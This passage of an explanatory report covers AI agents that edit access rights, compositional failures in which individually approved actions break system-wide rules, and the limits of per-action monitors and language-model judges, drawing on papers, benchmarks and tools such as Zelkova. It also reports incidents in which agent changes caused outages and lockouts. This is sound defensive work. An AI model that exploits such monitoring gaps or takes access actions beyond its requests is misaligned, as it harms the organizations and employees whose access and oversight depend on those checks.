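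The lack of a clear public case is weak evidence of how often such cascades happen. If 300 organizations had let agents edit access rights for a year and had all reported honestly, zero cascades would suggest a rate below about 1% per organization per year, at the 95% confidence level. Nobody has published how many organizations let agents do this or what share of incidents they disclose. The number of organizations is probably small, since Microsoft's agents, the best documented, mostly need a person's approval before they change a live sign-in rule.

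Disclosure is also patchy. The Kiro incident became public after two months, through unnamed sources, and AWS never released its internal report, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Fortune reports that an internal Amazon document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but someone deleted the reference to AI's role before the meeting about the retail outages. The PocketOS case is known in detail because the company's founder was angry enough to publish it. Companies have little reason to disclose smaller incidents, such as accidentally locking out their own staff for an afternoon.

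Some companies may not know that an agent changed access rights. If an agent works under an employee's account, as AWS's tools effectively did, according to the Financial Times, the access system's log may show only that the employee made the change.

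## Why individually correct actions can add up to a harmful result

The recorded incidents mostly involved ordinary errors, so the claim that harm can also follow when every step is correct rests mainly on logic, with some support from laboratory tests.

### What a per-action check tests

A per-action check looks at one proposed action by itself and allows or blocks it. When an agent tries to add an employee to a group, the check verifies the agent's identity and its permission to edit that group. It may also test the arguments (the details of the request), such as whether the employee's account exists and whether the end date is within the company's limit.

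A check can do all of this correctly without determining what the employee will be able to do afterwards. It usually doesn't account for the state the edit will produce, the agent's earlier actions, or what other agents are doing at the same moment. But many of an organization's rules depend on these things. "No one may both create suppliers and approve payments" is a system-wide rule, meaning that it must hold across the whole system after every change. A compositional failure occurs when actions that each passed their own check together break a system-wide rule.

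### Two worked examples

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle access requests. In March, the purchasing manager asks it to let Dana, a clerk, add suppliers to the accounting system while a colleague is on leave. The manager is entitled to ask, and the agent has permission to grant the right, so the check passes. In June, in a separate run, the finance manager asks the agent to let Dana approve payments of up to $20,000. The check passes again for the same reasons.

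If an agent grants an employee, Dana, the right to register suppliers and then the right to approve payments, she can register an invented company with her own bank details and approve payments to it. The two grants break separation of duties, the rule that no one person may hold two rights that together allow fraud or serious error. Each right is harmless alone, and the result would be the same if the requests had arrived in the opposite order, so neither grant can be singled out as the mistake.

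Dana receives the right to create suppliers in March and the right to approve payments in June, but the rule forbids anyone to hold both. A check that receives only the June request cannot determine whether she can already create suppliers. The company could forbid the agent to grant payment approval rights to anyone, but then the agent couldn't grant them to people who should have them.

Even a check of the current state can fail. Suppose a company has two emergency administrator accounts, A and B, and requires that at least one always exist. An agent may therefore remove one only after confirming that both exist. One agent removes accounts that nobody has used for a year, and another removes accounts whose owners have left the company. If the first agent selects A, the second selects B, and both check before either removes an account, both checks pass and the company is left with no emergency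 administrator account.

| Time | Unused-accounts agent | Leavers agent | Emergency administrators left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Counts two | | 2 |
| 10:00:01 | | Counts two | 2 |
| 10:00:02 | Removes A | | 1 |
| 10:00:03 | | Removes B | 0 |

Both counts were accurate, and either removal alone would have left one administrator. Database engineers call this pattern write skew, and people working by hand can cause it too. It can also happen over a longer period. If each removal waits two days after the count for a manager's approval, another removal in that time can make the count wrong.

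### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a program can enforce by watching another program run. The watching program, called an execution monitor, observes the steps of a single run and stops it just before a step that would break the rule. The monitor has no information about what the watched program will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances. Firewalls and most access checks in operating systems work this way.

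Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

- Whether a run complies depends on that run alone, not on other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing later in the run can repair the breach.
- Any run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three are called safety properties and have the form "this bad thing never happens". "Only people with the right to a file may open it" is a safety property. "Nobody has to wait forever for access" is not, because however long someone has waited, access may still come. Setting a maximum wait of one hour turns it into a safety property, but a monitor still cannot enforce it, because stopping a program does not stop time from passing. In an access system, a monitor can block an edit that would cause a lockout, but stopping the agent after the edit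 does not restore access for the people already locked out.

Schneider's monitors can keep a record of earlier steps. In his simplest example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file, so the monitor only has to record whether a read has taken place. In another, the monitor keeps a full table of who has which rights to what, and updates it whenever someone grants or removes a right. Basin et al. (2012) also include history-dependent access rules among those a monitor can enforce. A monitor attached to the company's access system could therefore catch Dana's second grant if it had recorded the first. The per-action check missed the second grant because it had no such record, but engineers can add one.

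Schneider points out that running two monitors together enforces the rules of both. It doesn't enforce a rule that neither contains. For example, if one monitor controls who may create suppliers and another controls who may approve payments, both can work perfectly while the same person gets both rights, because neither has a rule against holding both.

Later researchers gave monitors more abilities, such as inserting or suppressing actions and using advance information about what a program might do. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes these extensions and a model that separates actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, if an administrator edits a group in a console that the monitor doesn't control, the monitor may detect a breach only after it has happened.

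Some rules fail Schneider's first condition, because whether one run is acceptable depends on other runs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a theory of these rules. In one of its examples, a system's possible outputs must not depend on a secret bit. A system that chooses freely between outputting 0, 1 or the secret meets this rule, because it can output 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. A system that always outputs the secret breaks the rule, but the first system could have produced any of its outputs, so someone who sees only the output "1" cannot tell which system produced it.

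### "Local Allow, Global Deny"

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, apply these ideas to AI agents. They define a compositional authorization failure as a run, or a pair of runs, that breaks a global policy even though every action passes its local check. Their global policy has five parts:

- **Intent:** the agent stays within the user's task.
- **Purpose:** what the agent discloses depends only on information that its purpose authorizes it to use.
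- **Provenance:** the agent doesn't pass on data from untrusted or unrelated sources in forbidden ways.
- **Consent:** disclosures stay within what the user agreed to, both one by one and in total.
- **Delegation:** the agent uses authority that someone has passed to it only after a fresh check that it is still valid.

A monitor with the right information can detect many breaches of this policy in a single run. Pandey and colleagues tested one such breach, in which an agent shares more calendar information in total than the user agreed to, although every disclosure passes its own check. Without a guard, an agent running Alibaba's Qwen3-30B did this in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the agent's declared purpose, it did so in 20 of 60 runs, a difference small enough to be chance. With a guard that tracked the total and blocked disclosures over the limit, it never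 did so, and the guard blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. An agent running another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

This experiment is the paper's closest to Dana's case, because in both a check has to account for what came before. But the agent in the experiment shared calendar information and didn't change anyone's access rights.

The purpose rule can fail in a way that is not visible in any single run. A scheduling assistant may tell others when its user is free, but its offers must not depend on why the user is busy. Pandey and colleagues describe two runs with the same free slots. The assistant offers slot 10 when a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 when that busy slot holds a confidential interview. Each offer is acceptable on its own because both slots are free. But if the reason for the busy slot determined the choice, someone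 who knew the pattern could infer the interview from the offer.

To state the rule exactly, let t and t′ be two runs. Then low(t) is the task and other non-sensitive inputs, and hi(t) is the sensitive context the agent can read. D(hi(t)) is the part of that context it may use for this purpose, here the free and busy times. Finally, α(obs(t)) is the part of its disclosure that the policy cares about, such as which slots it offers. A set of runs follows the rule if, for every pair of runs t and t′ in the set:

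if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

In other words, if the task and the authorized information are the same, the disclosure must be the same.

Suppose a monitor judges one run at a time and never flags a compliant run. A set that contains only the run t follows the rule, because t can only be compared with itself and its disclosure is equal to itself. Every run is therefore compliant when judged alone, so the monitor never flags anything. It misses every breach of this kind, even if it uses a very capable language model.

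The proof is this short because it follows mostly from the definition of the rule, and the result depends heavily on the monitor never raising a false alarm. A monitor that blocked every offer once the assistant had read the reasons for busy slots would stop the leak, but it would also block many honest offers. Pandey and colleagues conclude that an organization can accept false alarms, test the agent afterwards on many sample cases, or compare runs during operation. The organization can also prevent the leak by generating each offer from the free and busy times alone, so that the reasons cannot influence the offer.

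Comparing runs doesn't always give a definite answer either. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an assistant may offer different slots in two runs by chance. Pandey and colleagues prove that for such agents no finite number of samples can give a certain answer in every case, so a comparison can provide only statistical evidence.

They also tested nine language models as judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model judged each of ten versions of the scheduling case three times. The table shows in how many of these 30 trials each model objected.

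| What the models judged | Objections in 30 trials |
|---|---|
| The leaking runs, one action at a time | 0 for eight models, 3 for Kimi-K2.6 |
| Harmless runs, one action at a time | 0 for seven models, 1 for Kimi-K2.6, 2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| An obvious breach, in which the agent forwarded data to an outsider | 30 for all nine |
| The two leaking runs together | 30 for eight models, 17 for Llama-4-Maverick |

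The results on the obvious breach show that the models were not simply approving everything. But a model that sees one action at a time lacks the information needed to find the leak, so it was almost certain to miss it. The comparison of two runs is more informative, because Llama-4-Maverick missed the leak in 13 trials even when it could see both runs. The paper does not report how often the models flagged pairs of harmless runs, so it is unclear how many false alarms they would raise when comparing runs.

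No leak of this kind occurred in 80 scheduling runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggests a rate below about 3.7% at the 95% confidence level. The first analysis had reported a leak, but the researchers traced it to a program that counted a difference in the agent's wording, even though the slots offered were identical.

### When checking the resulting state is enough

Dana's two grants came from separate runs, but both changed the same access system, and its records now show both rights on her account. Those records can reveal her case without a comparison of alternative runs. The two calendar runs, by contrast, are alternatives that show what the assistant would do under different explanations for the busy slot, and no record contains both.

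An organization can catch both worked examples by making changes one at a time and testing the state that each change would produce. For each proposed change, the access system would:

1. hold back all other changes
2. read the current state
3. work out what the state would be after the change
4. test the system-wide rules on that new state
5. make the change or refuse it, then move on to the next one

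With this procedure, the system makes the March grant, which lets Dana create suppliers. In June, it refuses the second grant because she would then have both rights. In the other example, the system lets the first agent remove administrator A, which leaves one. When the leavers agent asks to remove B, the system counts one administrator and refuses because the removal would leave none.

If a rule holds at the start, and the system accepts only changes after which the rule still holds, then by induction it holds after any number of changes. The check doesn't need a record of earlier actions or of which agents took them, because the current state already contains the effects of those actions.

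This guarantee holds only if every change, including manual ones, goes through the procedure. The check must also read all the relevant rights, which is harder if the company creates suppliers in one application and approves payments in another. The system must also block other changes from the time it reads the current rights until it has made its own change. If it checks two removals and then queues them, both can pass even though they are harmful together.

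The procedure refuses whichever request comes second, even if it is the more important one. The company may need Dana to approve payments more than it needs her to create suppliers, particularly if her colleague has returned from leave. A person then has to decide which right she should keep.

Some rules depend on what access is used for, which the resulting permissions may not show. A company might let contractors use its customer database only to move the data to a new system. The access record looks the same whether a contractor is moving the data or copying the customer list for a competitor.

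An access agent could also produce a version of the calendar problem. Suppose it decides whose temporary access to renew, and it is allowed to consider a person's job and team but not their sick leave. It renews one analyst's access and lets another's expire. Both outcomes are permitted, and the resulting permissions show only who has access. To find out whether sick leave affected the decision, the company would have to compare the agent's decisions on cases that differ only in sick leave.

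Other failures come from facts that the access system doesn't record. If Dana has two unlinked accounts under different names, each can have one of the conflicting rights without the system detecting a violation. The system may count one emergency administrator even though the only person who knows that account's password has left. In the earlier payroll case, the access records showed that the service account could read salaries, but not that employees' pay depended on it.

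Checking the state that results from a change also requires someone to write the rules. The agent that gave 40 contractors a path to production secrets broke no rule in either system, so this check would have let the change through. Someone has to decide which pairs of rights are dangerous, and a company with 200 distinct rights has 19,900 possible pairs.

### Longer sequences of actions

*Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same problem arises well beyond access systems. In one example, an agent divides the capacity of a 5G mobile network among "slices" (separate virtual networks) and repeatedly lowers the priority of the slice used for public safety. Each change passes its local check, but the slice then misses the required time limit for recovery. In a hospital example, an agent brings forward several discharges, each for a good reason, but together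 they break a rule about how long patients must stay under observation.

The work is a research agenda without experiments, so its examples show how such failures could happen but not how often they do. Both examples also involve time, which limits what a monitor can do. A monitor could block the agent's next change to the public-safety slice, but if the slice already has too little capacity, blocking the agent won't restore it before the deadline, so something else has to.

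Lotfi and colleagues write that current guards check each action without tracking how the system changes. They also mention recent work that enforces handwritten rules about state and timing while an agent runs. By their account, however, those rules don't come from the standards and policies that govern the agent's work, and the guards monitor only one agent at a time. Monitoring one agent is not enough in the emergency administrator example, because a guard with a complete record of the leavers agent's actions would still have no record that another agent had just removed administrator A.

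They add that one agent may make thousands of calls to other software while a person reviews only a handful of its decisions. At AWS's re:Invent conference in 2026, chief executive Matt Garman made a related argument about long runs. According to ITWeb, he said that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps leaves a success rate of about 35%. He used the figure to introduce AWS Greenlight, a service that checks agents' actions against a company's rules.

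If each step succeeds with probability 0.999, the probability that all 1,000 succeed is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. It also assumes that a single error ruins the whole run. TecnoAndroid's *Amazon Web Services, agenti IA affidabili solo nel 35% dei casi* (2026) states this second assumption explicitly, saying that one wrong step is enough to send the wrong payment or delete data.

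Real errors may cluster. Suppose an agent gets 10% of steps wrong in the 1% of runs where it misunderstands its task, and none in the rest. Its average error rate is still 0.1% per step, yet about 99% of its runs succeed. Repairing errors also raises the success rate. If errors are independent and a check catches and repairs nine out of ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.01%, and about 90% of runs finish without an unrepaired error. Garman's figure is roughly right for the case he describes, but a company can't use it to predict its own success rate without knowing how its agent's errors are distributed and which ones it can undo.

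For many tasks, it makes more sense to count the errors than to ask whether a run had any. Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* (2026) reports an example from Shawn Bice of AWS. If an airline makes 100,000 booking changes a day and 1% go wrong, 1,000 passengers could be stranded, but the other 99,000 still travel. Counting errors can also suit some access changes, since adding one person to the wrong group may affect only that person. For others, a single error matters more than the total, because removing the last emergency administrator can prevent anyone from repairing a lockout.

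Both calculations count steps that go wrong. In the two worked examples, every step passed its check, so the error rate by this measure was zero, and making the agent more accurate at each step would not have prevented either failure. The opportunities for such failures also grow faster than the number of steps, because any two changes might conflict, and 1,000 changes form 499,500 pairs. If, for illustration, one pair in a million broke a system-wide rule, a company would expect about 0.5 breaches from 1,000 changes and about 50 from 10,000.

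## Predicting who gains and who loses access

A check of system-wide rules would have missed the edit that gave contractors a path to production secrets. An organization can catch such an edit with cascade analysis, which means working out who and what a change will affect in connected systems before anyone makes it. The organization then compares the predicted changes in access with the request.

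### Comparing access before and after

A program can carry out the analysis in six steps:

1. Copy the access graph, including denials and sign-in rules.
2. Apply the proposed change to the copy.
3. Recompute each account's effective access.
4. Subtract the old access from the new, and the new from the old.
5. Test the system-wide rules on the new state.
6. Look up when each account last used the access it would lose.

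Let E be the set of account-resource pairs in which the account can use the resource before the change, and let E′ be the same set after the change. Then:

gained = E′ − E

lost = E − E′

The minus sign removes from one set everything that is also in the other. If a clerk can open files 1 and 2 before a change and files 2 and 3 after it, she gains file 3 and loses file 1. File 2 is in both sets, so she neither gains nor loses it.

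The program can also compare the result with the request. If W is the set of pairs the requester wanted, then gained − W is the surplus access, and W − E′ is the access the requester wanted but the change would not provide.

Pairs of account and resource leave out what the account may do with the resource. If a clerk who could read the salary file gains permission to edit it, the pair (clerk, salary file) is in both E and E′, so the subtraction shows no change. A practical analysis therefore compares triples of account, action and resource.

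The simplest way to recompute effective access is to search the graph from every account, but this can be slow. In the network of about 4.5 million edges that Dunagan and colleagues mapped, searching from every node could require examining up to 1.6 trillion edges. When a change adds a single edge, the program needs only two searches. One runs backward from the start of the edge to find the accounts that can reach it, and the other runs forward from its end to find the resources it leads to. Together they examine at most about 9 million edges in that network. Deleting an edge takes more work, because the program has to search again from each affected account to find which resources it can still reach by another path.

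### Why the number of affected pairs does not measure harm

In the contractor case, the edit creates 160 new pairs. The manager wanted 40 of them, so the other 120 are surplus. Nobody had to write a rule about contractors and secrets beforehand, because the request shows which access the manager wanted.

Deleting the payroll account's group creates no new pairs and removes one, the service account's access to the payroll database. That single lost pair stops everyone's pay. The other worked example, in which the clerk Dana receives the right to approve payments after the right to create suppliers, adds only one right, and it is exactly what the finance manager asked for. Each of the three cases needs a different test:

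| Change | Gained | Lost | What can reveal the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the contractors' group to the wiki group | 160, of which 40 were wanted | 0 | Comparing the gains with the request |
| Delete the payroll account's group | 0 | 1 | A record of earlier use, or the job schedule |
| Let Dana approve payments | 1, which was wanted | 0 | The rule on separation of duties |

The number of pairs a change affects can usefully warn that it reaches further than the requester expected, but a small number doesn't show that the change is safe. A change that lets 5,000 employees open the canteen menu creates 5,000 pairs and harms nobody. If a company sent only changes that affect more than 100 pairs to a reviewer, the reviewer would see the menu and the contractors but not the payroll deletion or Dana's second right.

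### Turning policies into formulas

A program can list every pair of account and resource only if there are finitely many of each. Cloud policies often use wildcards, so one line covers every file in a folder, including files that nobody has created yet. They may also depend on conditions such as the network a request comes from. There are then too many possible requests to list.

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) describes Zelkova, the tool AWS uses for this. Zelkova translates each policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. In the paper's example, policy X lets students read a university course's exam, and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students cannot read the answers.

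Let p be the person, a the action and r the file. The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not". In slightly simplified form:

X = (a = read) ∧ [(p = student ∧ r = exam) ∨ (p = assistant ∧ (r = exam ∨ r = answers))]

Y = (a = read) ∧ (r is in the course folder) ∧ ¬(p = student ∧ r = answers)

Suppose an administrator wants to replace policy X with policy Y. Y would newly allow the requests that make Y ∧ ¬X true and stop allowing those that make X ∧ ¬Y true. For each formula, an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, can find an example or prove that none exists, without listing all the requests.

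The solver proves that no request satisfies X ∧ ¬Y, so nobody loses access. It can find many requests that satisfy Y ∧ ¬X. For instance, a student could read the class roster, and a stranger could read the answers because the denial applies only to students. Any such request is a counterexample to the claim that Y grants no extra access.

A proof covers every possible request, including those that a tester would not think to try. In an example from Backes and colleagues, two policies each let anyone send messages to a queue on condition that the source is "mytopic", but one of them adds the prefix "ForAllValues" to the condition. With the prefix, the condition applies only to requests that name a source, so anyone can send messages to the queue by leaving the source out. A tester would find this only by trying a request with no source.

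Wildcards make the comparison PSPACE-complete, which means a program can always work out the answer in principle, but no known method is fast in every case. Zelkova still answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. It returned "unknown" when the solver ran out of time or a policy contained something Zelkova could not handle. A guardrail should treat "unknown" as a failed check, because otherwise an agent could get a change through by writing an unusual policy.

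### Checks that customers can run

AWS offers a comparison of this kind in IAM Access Analyzer, a tool for examining permissions. Its *CheckNoNewAccess* check compares an existing policy with an updated one. According to AWS, it returns PASS if the updated policy allows no new access and FAIL if it allows any. Customers can also replace the existing policy with a reference policy to test the updated one against a fixed limit. Another check, *CheckAccessNotGranted*, tests whether a policy allows particular actions or gives access to particular resources.

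Companies other than AWS also use this method. Huawei Cloud's *Checking Whether a Policy Has New Access* documents a similar check for its customers. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes how the software company Stedi built a system on Microsoft's Z3 solver and uses it to show that its own employees cannot reach customer data.

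A check for new access does not protect against lockout. If an agent deletes the line that lets a payroll program read salaries, the new policy passes because it allows nothing extra. In principle, running the check with the old and new policies swapped would reveal the loss, because the old policy grants access that the new one lacks.

A larger limitation is that the check compares only policy documents. The agent in the contractor case edited a group in the company's directory and left every cloud policy unchanged. The check would find no difference in any of those policies, even though 40 more people could now use the role they govern.

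An older tool, Margrave, shows both the access gained and the access lost when a policy changes. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presents it as a tool for analyzing role-based policies. Margrave can test a policy against written rules, but it doesn't need rules to compare two versions of a policy. Instead of an SMT solver, it uses a form of decision diagram, which branches on the details of a request to reach a decision.

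A Margrave tutorial from Brown University uses a college's grade database to show how to find flaws in an access policy by testing it against rules and by comparing successive versions. The comparison finds many of the same flaws as the tests. This shows why comparison is useful when an administrator has not foreseen a danger, but the example was written for teaching and doesn't show how many flaws a comparison would find in a real company.

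The thesis *Margrave* describes a later version that accepts several policies at once and returns every scenario that matches a question. An administrator can use it to list all the consequences of a "seemingly innocent policy change", but someone still has to recognize which ones are unwanted.

The conference talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* presents a simplified version of Zelkova and argues that Zelkova's formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". AWS's figures give this some support. AWS had built an extension for difficult wildcard patterns, but among a million checks in which the solver found an example, the extension was the fastest solver in only 525. Most real policies are apparently simple for a solver. They can still be hard for a person to read, as the message queue shows, and a single overlooked request can be enough to expose data.

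### When several policies decide together

Even a correct analysis of every policy can give the wrong answer about access, because AWS often combines several policies to decide on one request. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, explain this with a role called Ace in one company's AWS account and a storage area called Photo in another's. Ace asks to read a file in Photo. One policy can be attached to Ace and another to Photo:

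| Policy on Ace | Policy on Photo | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lets Ace's account read | Deny |
| Lets Ace read Photo | None | Deny |
| Lets Ace read Photo | Lets Ace's account read | Allow |

The policy on Photo trusts Ace's account as a whole without naming Ace, and the administrator of that account passes the permission on to Ace. Taken alone, the policy on Photo does not allow Ace to read the file in any of the three cases. A program that checked each policy separately and required both to allow access would therefore predict a denial in the last case, where AWS allows the request.

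Barnett and colleagues built a tool that follows such delegation. It evaluates Photo's policy twice, with Ace and then Ace's account as the requester, and combines the results as AWS does. Its decisions matched those of the real software on all of the about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests they tested. The tests also exposed two special cases that AWS's documentation had not described correctly, which suggests that an agent relying on the documentation alone could mispredict a change. The tool answered 99% of a million requests within 349 milliseconds.

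One team at Amazon uses this tool before it changes service control policies, which limit what anyone in an organization, or part of it, can do. The team checks that the proposed policies neither allow forbidden access nor remove permissions that applications need. Of the tools described here, this comes closest to a full cascade analysis, because it combines several policies and looks for both surplus access and lockout. It still depends on knowing which permissions the applications need. Barnett and colleagues, who all work at AWS, report how fast the tool is and how well it matches AWS's decisions, but not how many harmful changes it has prevented.

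### A language model's repairs and a solver's checks

A solver can also check changes that a language model writes. *CloudFix* (Hall, Ungaro and Eiers, 2025) tested this on 282 faulty AWS policies that users had posted in a support forum. For each policy, the researchers generated a list of requests it had to allow and requests it had to deny. A language model rewrote the policy, and a solver checked the new version against the list. If any request still had the wrong result, the model tried again, up to five times.

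In one version of the experiment, the model received only the policy and the list. In the other, a solver first identified the lines responsible for each wrong decision, and the model received that diagnosis as well. The table shows how often the best of the attempts handled every listed request correctly:

| Requests in the list | Without the diagnosis | With the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.2% | 84.0% |
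| 20 | 52.8% | 60.3% |
| 30 | 22.3% | 54.3% |
| 50 | 0% | 2.5% |

The diagnosis clearly helped with shorter lists, but both methods almost always failed with 50 requests. These results come from CodeLlama-7B, a small model that anyone can download and run. With 30 requests and the diagnosis, three other small models fully repaired between 6.7% and 13.8% of the policies. The researchers did not test larger models on this task, so the table is weak evidence of how well a more capable model would do.

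For a full repair in this experiment, the solver proves only that the new policy handles the listed requests correctly. It doesn't compare the old and new policies on other requests. In some failed repairs, the model removed a restriction on network addresses or replaced the real account with an invented one. If a model removes the network restriction and the list contains no request from a forbidden network, the solver will accept the result. An organization could close this gap by having the solver also search for any request that the new policy allows and the old one did not, then comparing the results with the change that was asked for.

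Someone must also produce the list of requests. In a small further test, Hall and colleagues had GPT-5 write the requests for ten policies from users' descriptions of their problems. After CodeLlama repaired the policies, they handled an average of 86.4% of those requests correctly, up from 46.7%. But GPT-5 had also been given the corrected version of each policy, so the test doesn't show that a model can work out what access a person wants from the description alone.

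### Predicting one change and predicting all later changes

Cascade analysis compares the present state with the state after one proposed change. It is much harder to determine whether some sequence of later changes could give an account a certain right. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that this problem is undecidable in general, which means no program can solve it for every access system.

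One model represents an access system as a table with a row for each account and a column for each resource an account might use. Each cell lists the account's rights to that resource. The system has a fixed set of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes rows and columns.

The proof builds an access system that imitates a Turing machine, a theoretical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each account represents one square of the tape, the rights in the table record the symbols, and the commands carry out the machine's steps. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another account. The commands leak a particular right only if the machine reaches its final state. No program can determine for every Turing machine whether it will reach that state, so none can determine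 for every access system whether the right will leak.

The problem becomes solvable in more restricted systems:

- **No new accounts or resources.** The table then has a finite number of possible states, so a program can in principle examine them all. The number can be enormous, since even 10 accounts, 10 resources and one kind of right allow 2^100 different tables.
- **One elementary operation per command.** Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that a program can always find the answer in such systems, although it may take a very long time.
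- **The take-grant model.** Here accounts can pass on rights only under a few fixed rules. Lipton and Snyder showed in 1977 that a program can find the answer in time proportional to the size of the graph.

To predict who gains and who loses access, the program can construct the state that would follow the proposed change and compare it with the current state. The proof of undecidability doesn't apply to this comparison because the program doesn't have to consider what anyone might do afterward. For policies with wildcards, the comparison can be slow in the worst case, but it is still decidable.

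Comparing two states can, however, miss access that someone could gain with one more edit. Suppose an agent gives a team leader the right to edit the wiki group's membership. She doesn't become a member, so the analysis shows no new path to the production secrets. But she can then add herself to the group and read them.

A program can account for this by treating anyone who can edit a group as already a member of it. The leader's path to the secrets then appears as soon as an agent proposes to give her that right. This approach also lists access that many people never use, so it is better for finding dangerous paths than for describing what people can do today.

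### Linking accounts across platforms

A solver's proof applies only to the policies and connections in its input, so a valid proof can still be wrong about the company's actual access if the access graph lacks a connection. Suppose an organization has recorded 95% of its connections, and the gaps are spread at random. The contractors' path to the secrets has five connections, one of which the proposed edit adds. The chance that the graph contains the other four is 0.95^4, or about 81%, so the analysis would miss the path in about one case in five.

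Missing connections can also cause false alarms. If the graph omits a second path by which a program reaches its database, the analysis will predict a lockout that would not happen. If the graph omits a rule that denies access, the analysis will report access that nobody has.

Connections between different companies' products are especially hard to record. *Cross-Vendor Sola ISPM Benchmark* (Yavin, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "Correlation Gap". Its example is an employee who appears as j.doe@okta.com in the identity provider and uses a role named JDoe-Dev on AWS. The two systems share no identifier, so a person or program has to infer that both names refer to the same employee.

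Yavin and colleagues tested whether AI agents can answer questions that depend on such links. They wrote 50 questions about a live company environment with eight platforms, including AWS, Okta, GitHub and Google Workspace. One question was which former employees still had access to AWS. The agent, made by Sola Security, turned each question into database queries and wrote an answer from the results. The researchers ran it with four language models and varied how much help it received. With full help, it had descriptions of the databases, examples of similar queries, and a map of how accounts on different platforms correspond.

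| Language model | Score without help | Score with full help | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.58 | 0.74 | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 34% |

With full help, Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score, 0.78, although only 60% of its answers were fully correct. It answered 30 of the 50 questions correctly, 18 partly correctly and 2 wrongly. Each partly correct answer earned half a point, so the score was (30 + 9) / 50 = 0.78.

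The agent's yes-or-no conclusions were much better, scoring 0.94. It could usually tell that a problem existed but often failed to list everyone involved. An incomplete list may be good enough for an auditor looking for places to investigate, but it is a serious weakness in cascade analysis, because the person missing from the list of people who gain access may be the one who should not have it.

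The scoring may also hide how much the agent's answers varied. For each question, the agent ran five times, and two language models graded every run. The most common of the ten grades became the final score. In the paper's example, a question receives full marks although only five of the ten grades are full marks. An organization that asks an agent once before making a change gets a single answer rather than the most common of several.

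Yavin and colleagues credit the map of accounts with the largest improvements, but their scores don't clearly support this. For Gemini and both Claude models, adding example queries to the database descriptions raised the score more than adding the map did. The paper's tables are inconsistent for GPT-5.5. For example, its score with full help is 0.69 in one table and 0.74 in another. The benchmark gives better evidence that an agent needs good information about the systems it examines than it does about which kind of information matters most.

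All five researchers work for Sola, which makes the agent they tested. The company's earlier benchmark, *Sola-Visibility-ISPM* (Engelberg, Koutsyi and colleagues, 2026), used human experts as well as AI graders. The experts judged 77% of the agent's answers to 77 questions about AWS, Okta and Google Workspace fully correct, but only half of the ten answers about security settings in Okta. The AI graders sometimes disagreed widely with the experts. On 14 questions about Google Workspace, the combined AI grade differed from the experts' grade by an average of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI graders were stricter on average on these questions, so their mistakes did not inflate the agent's score, but such differences make scores from AI graders alone less certain.

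Both benchmarks test whether an agent can describe current access, but not whether it can predict the effect of a change or carry one out. An agent that describes current access incorrectly will probably mispredict changes too, but accurate descriptions don't establish that its predictions will be right.

### Old records, hidden permissions and rare use

A complete graph also becomes outdated. Suppose a company makes 240 access changes a day, evenly through the day, and refreshes its copy of the graph every night. The copy is missing an average of 120 changes. If an administrator gives the engineering group a new role in the morning, an analysis that afternoon would omit the role when calculating what contractors gain by joining the group. Refreshing the copy every hour would reduce the average to five missing changes.

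Many permissions exist only inside an application. The company's directory may show that Dana can open the accounting system, but only the accounting system records that she can create suppliers or approve payments. If the graph treats the whole application as one resource, her second right creates no new pair, because she could already open the system in March. The analysis would then report that nobody gained or lost anything. It needs the application's own list of rights to detect the conflict.

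Looking up recent use has a similar problem, because the answer depends on where the records come from and how far back they go. A sign-in log shows that a service account was active, but it may not show which database the account opened. The database's own log can show this if the company keeps it long enough. In the payroll case, the agent deleted the group 91 days after the account's last run, so a 90-day log would not have included that run.

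The risk is greater for jobs that run less often. If a job runs once a year and the company keeps logs for 90 days, an analysis on a random day would miss the job about 75% of the time. Keeping 13 months of logs would solve the problem for annual jobs, but not for emergency accounts, which may go unused for years because nothing has gone wrong. For these accounts, the organization needs a separate record of who owns the access and what it is for.

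## Human approval of consequential changes

Cascade analysis can show that an edit would let 40 contractors read production secrets, but not whether the company wants that. Organizations usually leave that decision to a person by using an approval gate, which holds a change until someone allows it. The gate's designers must decide which changes it holds, who reviews them, what the reviewer sees, and what happens if the reviewer refuses or never answers.

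### Which changes to send to a person

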